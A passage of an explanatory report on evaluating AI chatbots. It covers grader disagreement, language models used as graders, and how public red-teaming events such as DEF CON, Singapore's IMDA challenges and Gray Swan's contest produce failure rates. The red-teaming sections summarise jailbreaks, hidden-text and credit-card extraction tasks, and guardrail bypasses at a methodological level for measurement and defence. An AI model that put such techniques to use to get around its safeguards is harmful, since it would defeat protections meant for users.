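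Graders also disagree about office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, but two professionals agreed only 71% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.42 if both outcomes were equally likely and there were no ties. Graders could sometimes tell which model had produced the work, since Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared opinion of a recognisable model.

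Two evaluations show how much agreement depends on what graders have to decide. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks with factual criteria, such as whether a calculated value falls within a tolerance or a required field is present. Its human graders agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders scored answers to open-ended business cases after writing their own marking criteria. Two graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time.

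| Evaluation | What graders decide | Humans with each other | Automated grader with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a reply meets a medical criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | Macro-F1 of 0.709 |
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better | 71% agree | 66% agree |
| Business cases | A score for an open-ended analysis | 46.7% within ten points | 40% within ten points |
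| MKA | Whether an answer passes a factual check | 99.8% agree | 96.2% agree |

The rows use different measures, so they don't rank the graders by skill. They suggest, though, that the pharmacist could get more agreement by replacing "gives safe advice" with separate questions, such as whether the reply advises against the combination and whether it names muscle damage. But the questions graders agree on may leave out what the hospital cares about. A reply could pass both checks and still be so reassuring that the patient takes the tablets. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents doing research, found a similar trade-off. Three experts who labelled the agents' failures reached a kappa of 0.85 overall, but labels tied to a concrete file or result were more reliable than labels about an agent's reasoning.

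### Why graders disagree

Differences in how harshly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench, so replacing the strictest physicians would have barely reduced it. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician gave them. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information had a larger effect on how often graders disagreed. Other physicians had separately tagged many of the patient messages by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where a message was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the facts were complete but medicine had no clear answer. The physicians apparently found it harder to agree on how a chatbot should handle a patient who hadn't said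 enough than on how it should handle an open medical question.

This is a weakness in how the test was written, and the pharmacist can fix it by adding the patient's other medicines to the message or by stating in the key that the chatbot must ask about them. Some disagreement will probably remain, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement and most of the rest is unexplained.

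Some of the disagreement may come from graders being inconsistent with themselves. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so this can't be measured there. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The hospital can measure this with little extra work by putting 20 old responses back into each grader's pile a few weeks later.

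Unclear instructions can also cause a lot of disagreement. For *LoCar* (2026), a benchmark of in-car assistants, three people judged each response and wrote down their reasons. They disagreed on 696 of 1,908 responses, and the researchers found through follow-up interviews that the main cause was ambiguous definitions. The researchers dropped the affected responses, clarified the guidelines and ran a second round on 1,200 responses. Without the written reasons and interviews, they could have mistaken the 696 disputes for differences of opinion.

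### Training and adjudication

Training helps when graders misunderstand the categories. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two people classified psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. After each of four practice rounds, they discussed their disagreements and revised the handbook. Kappa rose from 0.496 in the first round to about 0.67 in the last, and was 0.64 on the full set of 2,336 statements. The 0.64 may overstate how reliable the labels are, because software had suggested labels for the full set, and two people who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree with each other.

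*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, sets out a procedure that a hospital could copy. Graders read definitions of each risk, then study a clearly safe example, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one. They label a pilot set of 15 or 30 responses and discuss the disputed cases. They can start the main grading only if their labels match the reference labels on at least 80% of the pilot set.

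A pilot of 30 responses screens graders only roughly. A grader who would agree with the reference labels 70% of the time in the long run has about a 16% chance of passing, and one who would agree 85% of the time has about a 15% chance of failing. If most of the pilot responses are safe, a grader can also pass by calling everything safe. The pharmacist should include about as many unsafe responses as safe ones and check agreement on each group separately.

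Adjudication means that another person settles the graders' remaining disputes. In *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark on hazards in cars, two safety engineers reviewed each sample and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer decided the rest. This works well when one grader has made a mistake that the other can point out. When both have defensible positions, the adjudicator's preference becomes the official answer, and later users can't tell there was a dispute unless the original votes are published.

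### Reporting the spread

Some disagreements remain after everyone has understood the question and checked the facts. The two pharmacists may differ over how much risk a patient should take, or over whether an anxious patient needs a warning or reassurance. Training them until they agree would raise kappa by hiding a choice that the hospital ought to make openly. The hospital can instead report that three of five pharmacists judged the reply unsafe, and show how the overall score changes under a stricter or more lenient rule.

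*How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) presents a framework for building videos of people making errors in practical tasks. Annotators mostly agreed on what counted as an error but agreed less on how plausible an error looked. The researchers used pilot rounds to clarify the wording of the questions without pushing for consensus, and they accepted the lower agreement on plausibility as a real difference in perception.

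Graders can also disagree because their cultures and experiences differ, and a majority vote then favours whichever group has more members on the panel. If four social-work students and one community member had voted on the gang-related tweets in Díaz and Smith's example, the students would have outvoted the better-informed grader. So a hospital should ask a lone dissenter to explain their grade before counting votes, and report results by group if it recruits graders from several communities.

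It is hard to prove that a remaining disagreement is genuine. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues that its annotators' disagreements were mostly not due to unclear guidelines. After the researchers refined the guidelines on about 50 pilot samples, all five annotators chose different labels in only about 1% of cases. But even five people choosing at random from five labels would all choose differently less than 4% of the time. Better evidence would be graders giving the same verdicts and reasons weeks later.

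### NIST's ARIA pilot

In a 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, reviewers who reread some of the crowdworkers' attacks often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. NIST has since tried a more elaborate grading process in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The tests used harmless stand-ins for real risks. In one scenario, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot beyond a certain episode, as a proxy for protecting confidential or dangerous information. The others involved planning meals around dietary restrictions and giving accurate travel advice. An application violated a guardrail if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it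 could not pass by refusing every question.

NIST tested AI applications with scripted prompts, red teamers who tried to break the guardrails, and field testers who used the applications normally. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the applications using questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Separate annotators graded the conversations. NIST planned to train them and give them reference material, because they would need to know a plot to recognise a spoiler.

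Seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues, as NIST (2025) reports. Four of them assessed risk, with 964 annotations between them. Before a step that NIST calls calibration, their answers on whether a guardrail had been violated were as follows:

| Answer | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Yes | 185 |
| No | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| Question not reached because of an earlier answer | 223 |

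The violation rate depends on which answers are counted. The 185 violations are 29% of the clear yes-or-no answers, 25% if "unable to determine" answers are included, and 19% of all 964 annotations. These are shares of annotations, not dialogues, because several annotators could assess the same dialogue.

After calibration, NIST counts 49 yes decisions and 218 no decisions. The violation rate is 18% among these 267 decisions and 29% among the original 964, but the tables don't show that calibration caused the difference. They don't match the two sets of decisions or establish that both cover the same dialogues. Annotators may have changed their minds, but NIST may also have merged several annotations into one decision or calibrated only some of the dialogues.

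Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) describe the planned calibration in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. Annotators would regularly discuss difficult cases and try to resolve discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. If they could not agree, NIST would keep their separate answers rather than take a majority vote. This is a sensible way to combine adjudication with reporting the spread of answers, but the document describes only the plan, not what happened in the pilot.

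The pilot's risk scores, which run from 0 to 10, are another reason to ask both testers and annotators. Field testers gave the television application a score of 5.00, while annotators gave it 3.58. For the travel application, testers gave the lower score, 1.67, and annotators gave 3.06. The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps don't measure agreement, but a single combined score would hide them.

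NIST used the highest result from scripted prompts, red-teaming and field testing as the overall score. The meal planner's overall score was therefore 6.30, based on a small number of scripted prompts, although it scored 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the scores do not yet account for uncertainty and should not be used to rank models.

### Language models as graders

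Specialists are expensive, and programs that compare answers by fixed rules can reject correct ones, as they did in the physics benchmarks. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM as the grader. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works in dietetics and clinical psychology. Ten specialists from each field each read 25 questions from their own field and chose the better of two answers to each question. GPT-4 chose between the same pairs of answers.

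| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist raised agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question if agreement was counted over the 25 questions. That is too little to show that the instruction helps. GPT-4's agreement with psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40% with the same instruction, though that comparison probably used even fewer questions.

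The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while psychologists often preferred a short answer that would not overwhelm a worried patient. GPT-4 also missed harmful advice. One psychologist condemned an answer for giving someone a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. The higher agreement with lay people should concern the hospital, because a grader can prefer the same answers as the public and miss what a specialist would object to.

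GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer graders can do much better on suitable criteria. The automated grader in *MKA* agreed with humans on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. *MKA* notes that this agreement rate is 96.4% of the rate between humans. But the humans disagreed with each other on only 0.2% of verdicts, while the grader disagreed with them on 3.8%, 19 times as often. Whether that is acceptable depends on which verdicts the grader gets wrong.

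Automated graders come close to matching the agreement rate between human graders on open-ended work, partly because that rate is low. The agreement rate for GDPval's automated grader was five points below the rate for professionals, and OpenAI still recommends human experts for that benchmark. In the business evaluation, human graders judged the automated grading acceptable or mostly acceptable 96% of the time, yet its scores were within ten points of theirs in only 40% of cases. Asking specialists whether a grade looks acceptable is evidently an easier test than having them grade first and comparing the results.

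An LLM grader may also be more consistent than people without being more accurate. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel of LLMs had slightly higher agreement than clinicians, 0.47 against 0.43. They think this probably reflects the models' consistency, not better medical judgement.

### Checking a model grader on a held-out sample

Like the chatbot, the LLM grader should be tested on material that nobody used to tune its instructions. Two pharmacists should grade this held-out set without seeing each other's verdicts or the LLM's, and a third should settle their disagreements. The hospital then compares the LLM's verdicts with the settled ones and reports how often the first two pharmacists agreed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) similarly measures agreement between two physicians on 50 cases as the standard for its automated grader.

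*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a more demanding design. Its developers took three random items for each of 53 diseases or conditions so that common conditions would not dominate the sample. Three senior physicians who had not written the criteria graded the responses independently. The developers then compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to break ties. This gave them a range of human performance to compare with the LLM grader's.

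The rule for accepting the grader is flawed because a smaller sample makes it easier to pass. The grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval, which is wider for smaller samples, includes their average. A hospital should instead set a minimum score in advance and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it. The physicians also graded responses from only one model. A hospital comparing two chatbots needs to check the grader on both, because it may misgrade one chatbot's responses more often due to their style.

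A random sample may contain few difficult cases. *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tests models on German tax law, oversampled statements that the automated grader had given partial credit. This is a good way to find mistakes, but the agreement rate on such a sample will probably be lower than on the whole test. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital has to weight each group by its share of the whole test.

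Suppose the chatbot answers each of the 200 items five times, and the LLM grader labels 100 of the 1,000 replies unsafe and 900 safe. The pharmacists check a random 50 of the "unsafe" replies and find that 40 really are unsafe. They also check a random 100 of the "safe" replies and find that three are unsafe. The estimated number of unsafe replies is:

100 × 40/50 + 900 × 3/100 = 80 + 27 = 107

The LLM rated 10% of replies unsafe, close to the pharmacists' estimate of 10.7%, and its estimated agreement with them is about 95%. But it missed roughly 27 of the 107 unsafe replies, or about a quarter. The two rates are close only because the LLM also wrongly labelled about 20 safe replies as unsafe.

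The estimate of 27 misses is uncertain, because three misses in a sample of 100 are compatible with anything from about 6 to 77 among the 900 "safe" replies. The range could be wider if several of the sampled replies answer the same item. The pharmacists can narrow the range by checking more of the "safe" replies. They need a fresh sample if they rewrite the grader's instructions to catch the errors they found, or if the hospital switches to another LLM as the grader.

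## Turning public red-team findings into measurements

Suppose the hospital opens its chatbot to the public for a weekend and invites people to make it give dangerous advice. A retired teacher gets it to approve taking simvastatin with clarithromycin, and both pharmacists agree that the reply is unsafe. The hospital now knows that its chatbot can make this mistake, but not whether it happens to one patient in two or one in 10,000.

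Public red-teaming events produce many findings like the teacher's. Over the past few years, organisers have learned to ask for more than single examples, but they still often publish percentages that can be mistaken for failure rates.

### Why one failure is not a rate

In ordinary software security, one working demonstration is usually enough to prove a flaw, because a faulty program will normally fail the same way again. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same message might get nine safe replies and then an unsafe one. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the hacking convention DEF CON, said in its announcement for 2024 that a developer can dismiss any single bad response as statistically irrelevant, since no model is right every time.

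The teacher chose her question because she hoped the model would fail on it, and she may have tried 40 others first, so her finding shows only that the failure rate is above zero. Even if she had asked only one question, drawn at random from real patients' messages, one failure in one try would be compatible with any failure rate from 2.5% to 100%.

Participants in a large event will probably find failures even in a very reliable model. At DEF CON in 2023, participants held 17,469 conversations. If a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 conversations on average, the chance of at least one failure in that many is 83%.

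Organisers often publish the share of submissions that judges accepted. This acceptance rate measures how well participants predict the judges' verdicts, not how often the model fails, because participants submit only the responses they already believe are failures. Suppose a volunteer has 100 conversations with a hospital's chatbot and submits six replies that look unsafe, and the judges accept five. The acceptance rate is 83%, but the volunteer found failures in only 5% of the conversations. The hospital then improves the chatbot, and in the next 100 conversations the volunteer finds one unsafe reply, which the judges accept. The acceptance rate has risen to 100%, although the share of conversations with a failure has fallen to 1%.

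### DEF CON 2023

The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers at DEF CON in August 2023. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and chose from 21 tasks on a *Jeopardy*-style board, and that seven judges scored their submissions. The tasks included making a model get a calculation wrong and making it describe an invented mountain or ocean as real. The contestants included 220 students, but the published figures don't show how many of the contestants had ML training.

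ITPro Today reports 2,702 submissions, but the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384, of which judges accepted 2,702. The slides are the better source because they list submitted and accepted conversations separately, and their figures for the 21 tasks add up to the stated total of 17,469 conversations.

The slides' percentages and averages are less dependable than their counts. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 accepted out of 6,384 submissions is 42.3%. The higher rate would be correct for about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps the judges had not yet graded the rest. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but 17,469 conversations among 2,244 people is an average of 7.8.

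ITPro Today reports that 76% of the attempts to produce faulty maths succeeded. This means that when contestants submitted what they thought was a wrong calculation, the judges agreed about three times in four. The figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots got calculations wrong, though a reader could easily take it that way.

The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, almost twice the overall rate. They may have been better at provoking failures, recognising what the judges wanted, or choosing tasks. An acceptance rate depends on all three skills as well as on the models' behaviour.

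Dividing the 2,702 accepted submissions by all 17,469 conversations gives 15%, which is closer to a failure rate but still isn't one. Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, including the model's replies, so a contestant could make several attempts in each. Contestants may have abandoned some conversations without noticing a failure. They also chose their own tasks, and held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 191 about whether a model treated questions on minority groups inconsistently.

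The 15% doesn't describe any particular product either, because the dataset did not identify the developer behind each response, according to the organisers' later report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra layers of protection.

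### DEF CON 2024

The next year's organisers chose a single target, OLMo, and asked for evidence of a pattern. OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and it ran with a separate filter called WildGuard to stop harmful requests. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). A report had to show that OLMo behaved differently from its model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it should perform.

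Judges sent most of the reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the participant had shown one more example of a known kind of failure without evidence that it happened systematically. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* had warned against this and suggested choosing a use, such as medical advice, and measuring where the model was safe or unsafe. But many participants came from computer security, where one example of a flaw is often enough, and were not used to assembling a body of evidence. The organisers had also deliberately given them little direction, hoping for surprising results.

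The judges offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. At the end of the first day, they stopped paying for single jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because participants could mass-produce them.

McGregor and colleagues follow one participant, whom they call the security engineer, through these changes. He first submitted single prompts that had produced harmful replies, and was frustrated when the judges would not accept them as sufficient evidence. The $50 awards kept him participating. He was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but after several conversations with them he learned to show that a failure was systematic. He won $2,350 in total, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The remaining $350 is equivalent to seven $50 awards.

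The organisers believe he would have given up without the small awards. They had no comparison group, so the case can't show which support mattered most. It does show that someone can learn to collect better evidence in two days, given money and repeated feedback. The feedback took a lot of work, and the organisers describe running what amounted to a help desk.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who had more relevant experience, won the prize for the best single report. A research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he found that OLMo gave legal advice readily and summarised laws that did not exist. He appears to be the "policy researcher" whom McGregor and colleagues describe as having a background in testing neural networks, the type of system on which LLMs are built. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges said the report was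 promising but needed 20 distinct prompts, so he wrote 12 more.

Those 20 prompts are good evidence that OLMo reliably failed on one type of request, but they don't give a failure rate for legal questions in general. Shea-Blymyer kept the first eight because they worked, and he made the others by changing the laws mentioned in his earlier prompts. The prompts also differ in kind from a person's question about a real tenancy law.

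The judges only had to decide whether to warn people against using OLMo for legal advice, so they didn't need a general rate. They added the warning to the model card. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed this use in another document, but the participants had not received it, so part of the flaw was in the documents provided for the event.

The results also apply only to the system the participants tested. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. A different set-up might have produced fewer failures with the same two models.

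Every prompt and reply was logged, so the judges could check whether participants had reported only the failures. In several cases, spot checks showed that the data did not support the participant's argument. But participants could not label each reply as safe or unsafe in the software, so they had to describe their verdicts in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider such labelling the most valuable feature they could add.

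Comparing the two years, CSET (2024) welcomed the higher standard of evidence but still asked what red-teaming measures. According to Shea-Blymyer, the event's organisers required reports in English from the second day because the judges had trouble grading replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

### Singapore 2024

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They looked for cultural bias in four models, first in English and then mostly in their own languages. The following month, 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results.

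| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Time available | Half a day | 12 days, at any hour |
| Responses flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged responses accepted by annotators | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |
| Accepted responses per participant | 25 | 6 |

The two acceptance rates are almost equal, meaning that annotators agreed with both groups' flags about equally often. This doesn't show that the online participants were as skilled as the specialists, because someone who flags a few obvious cases can have the same acceptance rate as someone who finds many subtle ones. Neither rate counts the biased replies that participants overlooked or the prompts that got an unbiased reply.

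Counts per person don't measure skill any better. The specialists worked in teams during a fixed session, while online participants could log in once and never return. IMDA's own figure is about 30 accepted responses per specialist, which would fit if 45 of the 54 were testers and nine were annotators. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same tasks, models and time, and the same annotators would have to grade both groups' responses in mixed order without knowing who submitted each one.

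IMDA did not expect the specialists to know how to evaluate a language model. Two online workshops collected examples of bias from each country, and the specialists then practised on the testing platform and received a guide with "right" and "wrong" prompts. They were told to imitate ordinary use rather than attack the model. Annotators had half a day of training, which included borderline cases.

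In one reply, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners. It gave the one convicted of gambling a Chinese name, the one convicted of drunkenness an Indian name and the one convicted of drug use a Malay name. A tester from Singapore recognised racial stereotypes that many outsiders would have missed. But a model that picked one name from each group and assigned them at random would produce this arrangement one time in six. The pattern would be convincing if it appeared in most of 20 conversations with different names, crimes and orders.

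Some prompts led the model to the answer they were meant to test for, and some of the guide's examples encouraged this. One described two lawyers, a woman and a man, with identical qualities, and asked for a one-word answer about which should make the boss's tea. An unbiased model forced to choose will pick the woman half the time, so the baseline for such a prompt is 50%, not zero. Another example, marked "right" because it mentioned an Indian chief executive, also stated that women cannot hold positions of authority.

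IMDA later acknowledged that models given forced choices might simply be picking the first option, and it suggested reversing the order. The specialists were following the guide, so the problem came from a lack of test-writing skill among the people who designed the event.

Each country's team tested three of the four models and wrote its own prompts, which differed between models. A model that received more forced-choice questions would look more biased than an equally biased model that received open questions. IMDA therefore warns that the exercise did not compare models on equal terms.

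Annotators had to label each response as harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a scale. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as regional bias, but many people in India do look for a partner from their own region. IMDA concluded that regional-language responses in particular needed more than one annotator.

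### What the Singapore percentages can support

Annotators accepted 49.2% of the flagged responses in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA treats the difference as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, though it notes that other factors, such as the testers' command of each language, may have affected it. That conclusion is plausible, but the 18-point gap could also come partly from stricter grading in English. IMDA's staff graded the English responses, while an annotator from each country graded those in its regional language.

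Testers also did the English exercise first, so they had more practice by the second one and could reuse their prompts. IMDA points out that regional languages accounted for 69.4% of all accepted responses, but also for 62.5% of the flagged ones.

IMDA describes its results by category as if they were failure rates, stating that 55.6% of all English prompts about race, religion or ethnicity led to a biased response. The figure is the share of flagged responses that were accepted, 115 out of 207. If testers had written 1,000 such prompts in total, those 115 responses would give a failure rate of 11.5%.

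The scoring rules also shaped IMDA's finding that 86.1% of accepted responses took only one prompt, which it reports as evidence that bias is easy to produce. Testers earned three points for a success with one prompt, two points with two, one point with three and nothing beyond that. The rule was a sensible way to collect the short examples IMDA wanted for a future benchmark, but it gave testers a strong reason to avoid longer conversations.

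### Later events

IMDA avoided subjective grading in its next challenge, which more than 80 people from 14 countries attended in January 2026. They included AI researchers, cybersecurity specialists, linguists and sociologists. They tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications rather than look for bias. An attempt succeeded only if the tester obtained the exact text, so nobody had to decide what counted as harmful.

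IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) also divides successes by all recorded attempts, which is a better denominator than flagged responses. The success rates for four broad types of attack ranged from 22% to 48% in English and from 26% to 59% in regional languages. They were higher in regional languages for three of the four types, though by only a percentage point for one of these. But attempts by the same person are not independent, because people learn from each failure. Someone who tries 50 times before succeeding also adds far more to the denominator than someone who succeeds at once.

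IMDA's most useful observation for a commissioner is that the same prompt sometimes extracted the text and sometimes did not. IMDA warns developers not to treat one refusal as evidence that a system is secure, and recommends repeated runs.

One tester in the challenge needed 58 attempts to succeed in English but only one in Khmer. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, gives different wordings for the two languages, while the full report describes the prompt as the same in both. Either way, one person's experience with one application can't show how much weaker the protection is in Khmer.

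The company Gray Swan ran a much larger event with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. It counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). That 3.4% success rate is barely comparable to the 60% from Singapore.

| Event | Successes | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 6,384 conversations submitted to judges | 42% |
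| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 | 17,469 conversations | 15% |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 1,335 | 2,209 responses flagged by testers | 60% |
| Gray Swan 2025 | 62,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |

The success rate also depends on who takes part. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that about a third of the more than 200 players in a contest solved every task, while many solved very few. If organisers invite only the winners to the next event, the success rate will probably rise even if the model stays the same.

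### From a finding to a failure rate

To turn the teacher's discovery into a measurement, the hospital has to decide which messages the rate should describe. The pharmacist could choose all messages from the past year in which a patient asks about two medicines that are dangerous together. She draws 20 of them at random, before anyone has tried them on the chatbot, and runs each one once. The chatbot gives unsafe advice in 18 cases.

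The observed failure rate is 90%, but another 20 messages might give a different result. A 95% interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the data. Its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(18 or more failures in 20, if the rate is 68.3%) ≈ 0.025

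P(18 or fewer failures in 20, if the rate is 98.8%) ≈ 0.025

The interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%. Twenty messages are enough to show that the chatbot fails on most questions of this kind, but too few to tell whether it fails on 70% or 95% of them.

If the chatbot had given safe advice all 20 times, the hospital would want to know how high the failure rate could still be. For a failure rate *p*, the chance of 20 safe replies in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

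(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one patient in seven would still pass this test about one time in 20. The test would need to be much larger for a result of no failures to be reassuring.

| Failures | Observed rate | Rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 0 of 59 | 0% | Up to 5% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | Up to 1% |
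| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 94% |

(Rows with no failures give a one-sided 95% limit, and the others give a two-sided 95% interval.)

These figures hold only for independent prompts drawn from a defined population. Suppose a volunteer tries 400 messages, finds 18 failures, and submits those 18 with two of the safe replies. The report shows 18 failures in 20, and a calculator will return the same interval of 68% to 99%. The actual failure rate was 18 in 400, or 4.5%. The calculation doesn't account for how the volunteer selected the examples, so the hospital needs a log of every attempt or a fresh sample.

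Running the same 20 messages five times each produces 100 replies but not 100 independent pieces of evidence. If *n* is the number of messages, *m* the number of runs of each, and *r* the correlation between replies to the same message, the replies are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 replies provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. Near copies of one successful prompt also add less information than independent prompts would, so the judges' request for 20 distinct prompts at DEF CON 2024 was sensible. However, changing a few names in a prompt doesn't make it independent of the original.

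The same arithmetic can test a developer's claims. OLMo's model card stated that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If that were true, four or more failures in 20 randomly drawn questions would occur less than 2% of the time, so four failures would be good evidence against the claim. Smaller shortfalls take many more questions to detect. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a refusal rate of 90% for one group should change the model card. A tester would need roughly 200 questions about that group to have an 80% chance of telling 90% from 95%.

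The prompts that made a model fail at an event are a poor sample for measuring that model. IMDA plans to build benchmarks from its challenge data, which is a good use of prompts that specialists worked hard to write. But suppose two chatbots each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A benchmark made from the first chatbot's failures will make it look far worse than it is, while the second will fail on only about 10% of the items. To compare the two fairly, the hospital should use the event to learn which kinds of message cause trouble, then have someone write or sample new ones.

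### The dispute over public red-teaming

The main arguments for public red-team events are their breadth and their participants' local knowledge. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer's own testers are often too similar to one another and rely on the developer's own categories of harm. General lists of risks also fit particular places badly, because local norms differ. Several of the paper's contributors helped organise such events, including the red-team exercise for NIST's ARIA pilot, which enrolled 457 members of the public.

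The Singapore results support the argument about local knowledge, because a testing team in California could have read the prisoners' conversation and seen nothing wrong. The argument about breadth is harder to check, because a large crowd can still focus on the same few problems, as the uneven choice of tasks at DEF CON 2023 suggests.

In the best-known criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including DEF CON 2023, and more than 100 research papers. Crowds with little time tended to focus on risks where they could succeed easily, so harder ones could remain untested. Organisers followed no common reporting standard, and only three of the six exercises included published examples of harmful behaviour. It was often unclear whether developers had fixed the problems testers found, and none of the exercises led a developer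 to withhold a model.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without protecting them. But they want developers to continue red-teaming alongside other evaluations, and they report that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence comes from public documents, so it may leave out fixes that developers made privately.

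DEF CON 2024 addressed part of this criticism with a written standard for what counted as a flaw, judges who asked for statistical evidence, and a visible consequence for each accepted report. But the consequence was usually a change to the model card, documentation that many chatbot users never read. McGregor and colleagues expect the warning about legal advice to make harm substantially less likely among responsible users, but they did not measure this. They also expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, which would protect users more directly.

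Some people support public red-teaming events for reasons other than measurement. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes public participation as a way to make people aware of how AI systems can fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre. An event can do both well without producing a usable percentage.

The two sides disagree more about what organisers and developers may claim after public testing than about what testers can discover. A single visitor's finding is a good reason to investigate. If nobody finds a problem over a weekend, that is weak evidence of safety, especially if most visitors had less than an hour and chose the easiest tasks. Before opening its chatbot to the public, the hospital should decide who will fix the problems visitors find, who will measure how often each one occurs, and at what failure rate it will take the chatbot offline.

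## Reading the score: contamination, elicitation and ceilings

Suppose the pharmacist finishes her 200 items, a colleague checks the answer key, and the hospital's chatbot scores 88%. That score overstates the chatbot's knowledge if the chatbot had already seen the answers, and understates what it can do if the tester chose poor settings or gave poor instructions. If some answers in the key are still wrong, 88% may be close to the highest score any chatbot could get.

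### How questions and answers reach a model

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, or in pages it can look up during the test. It can begin before the test is written, because a pharmacist who is short of ideas may adapt questions from a textbook or an old licensing exam. Such questions are often already online, as *BenchMarker* found with MMLU's questions.

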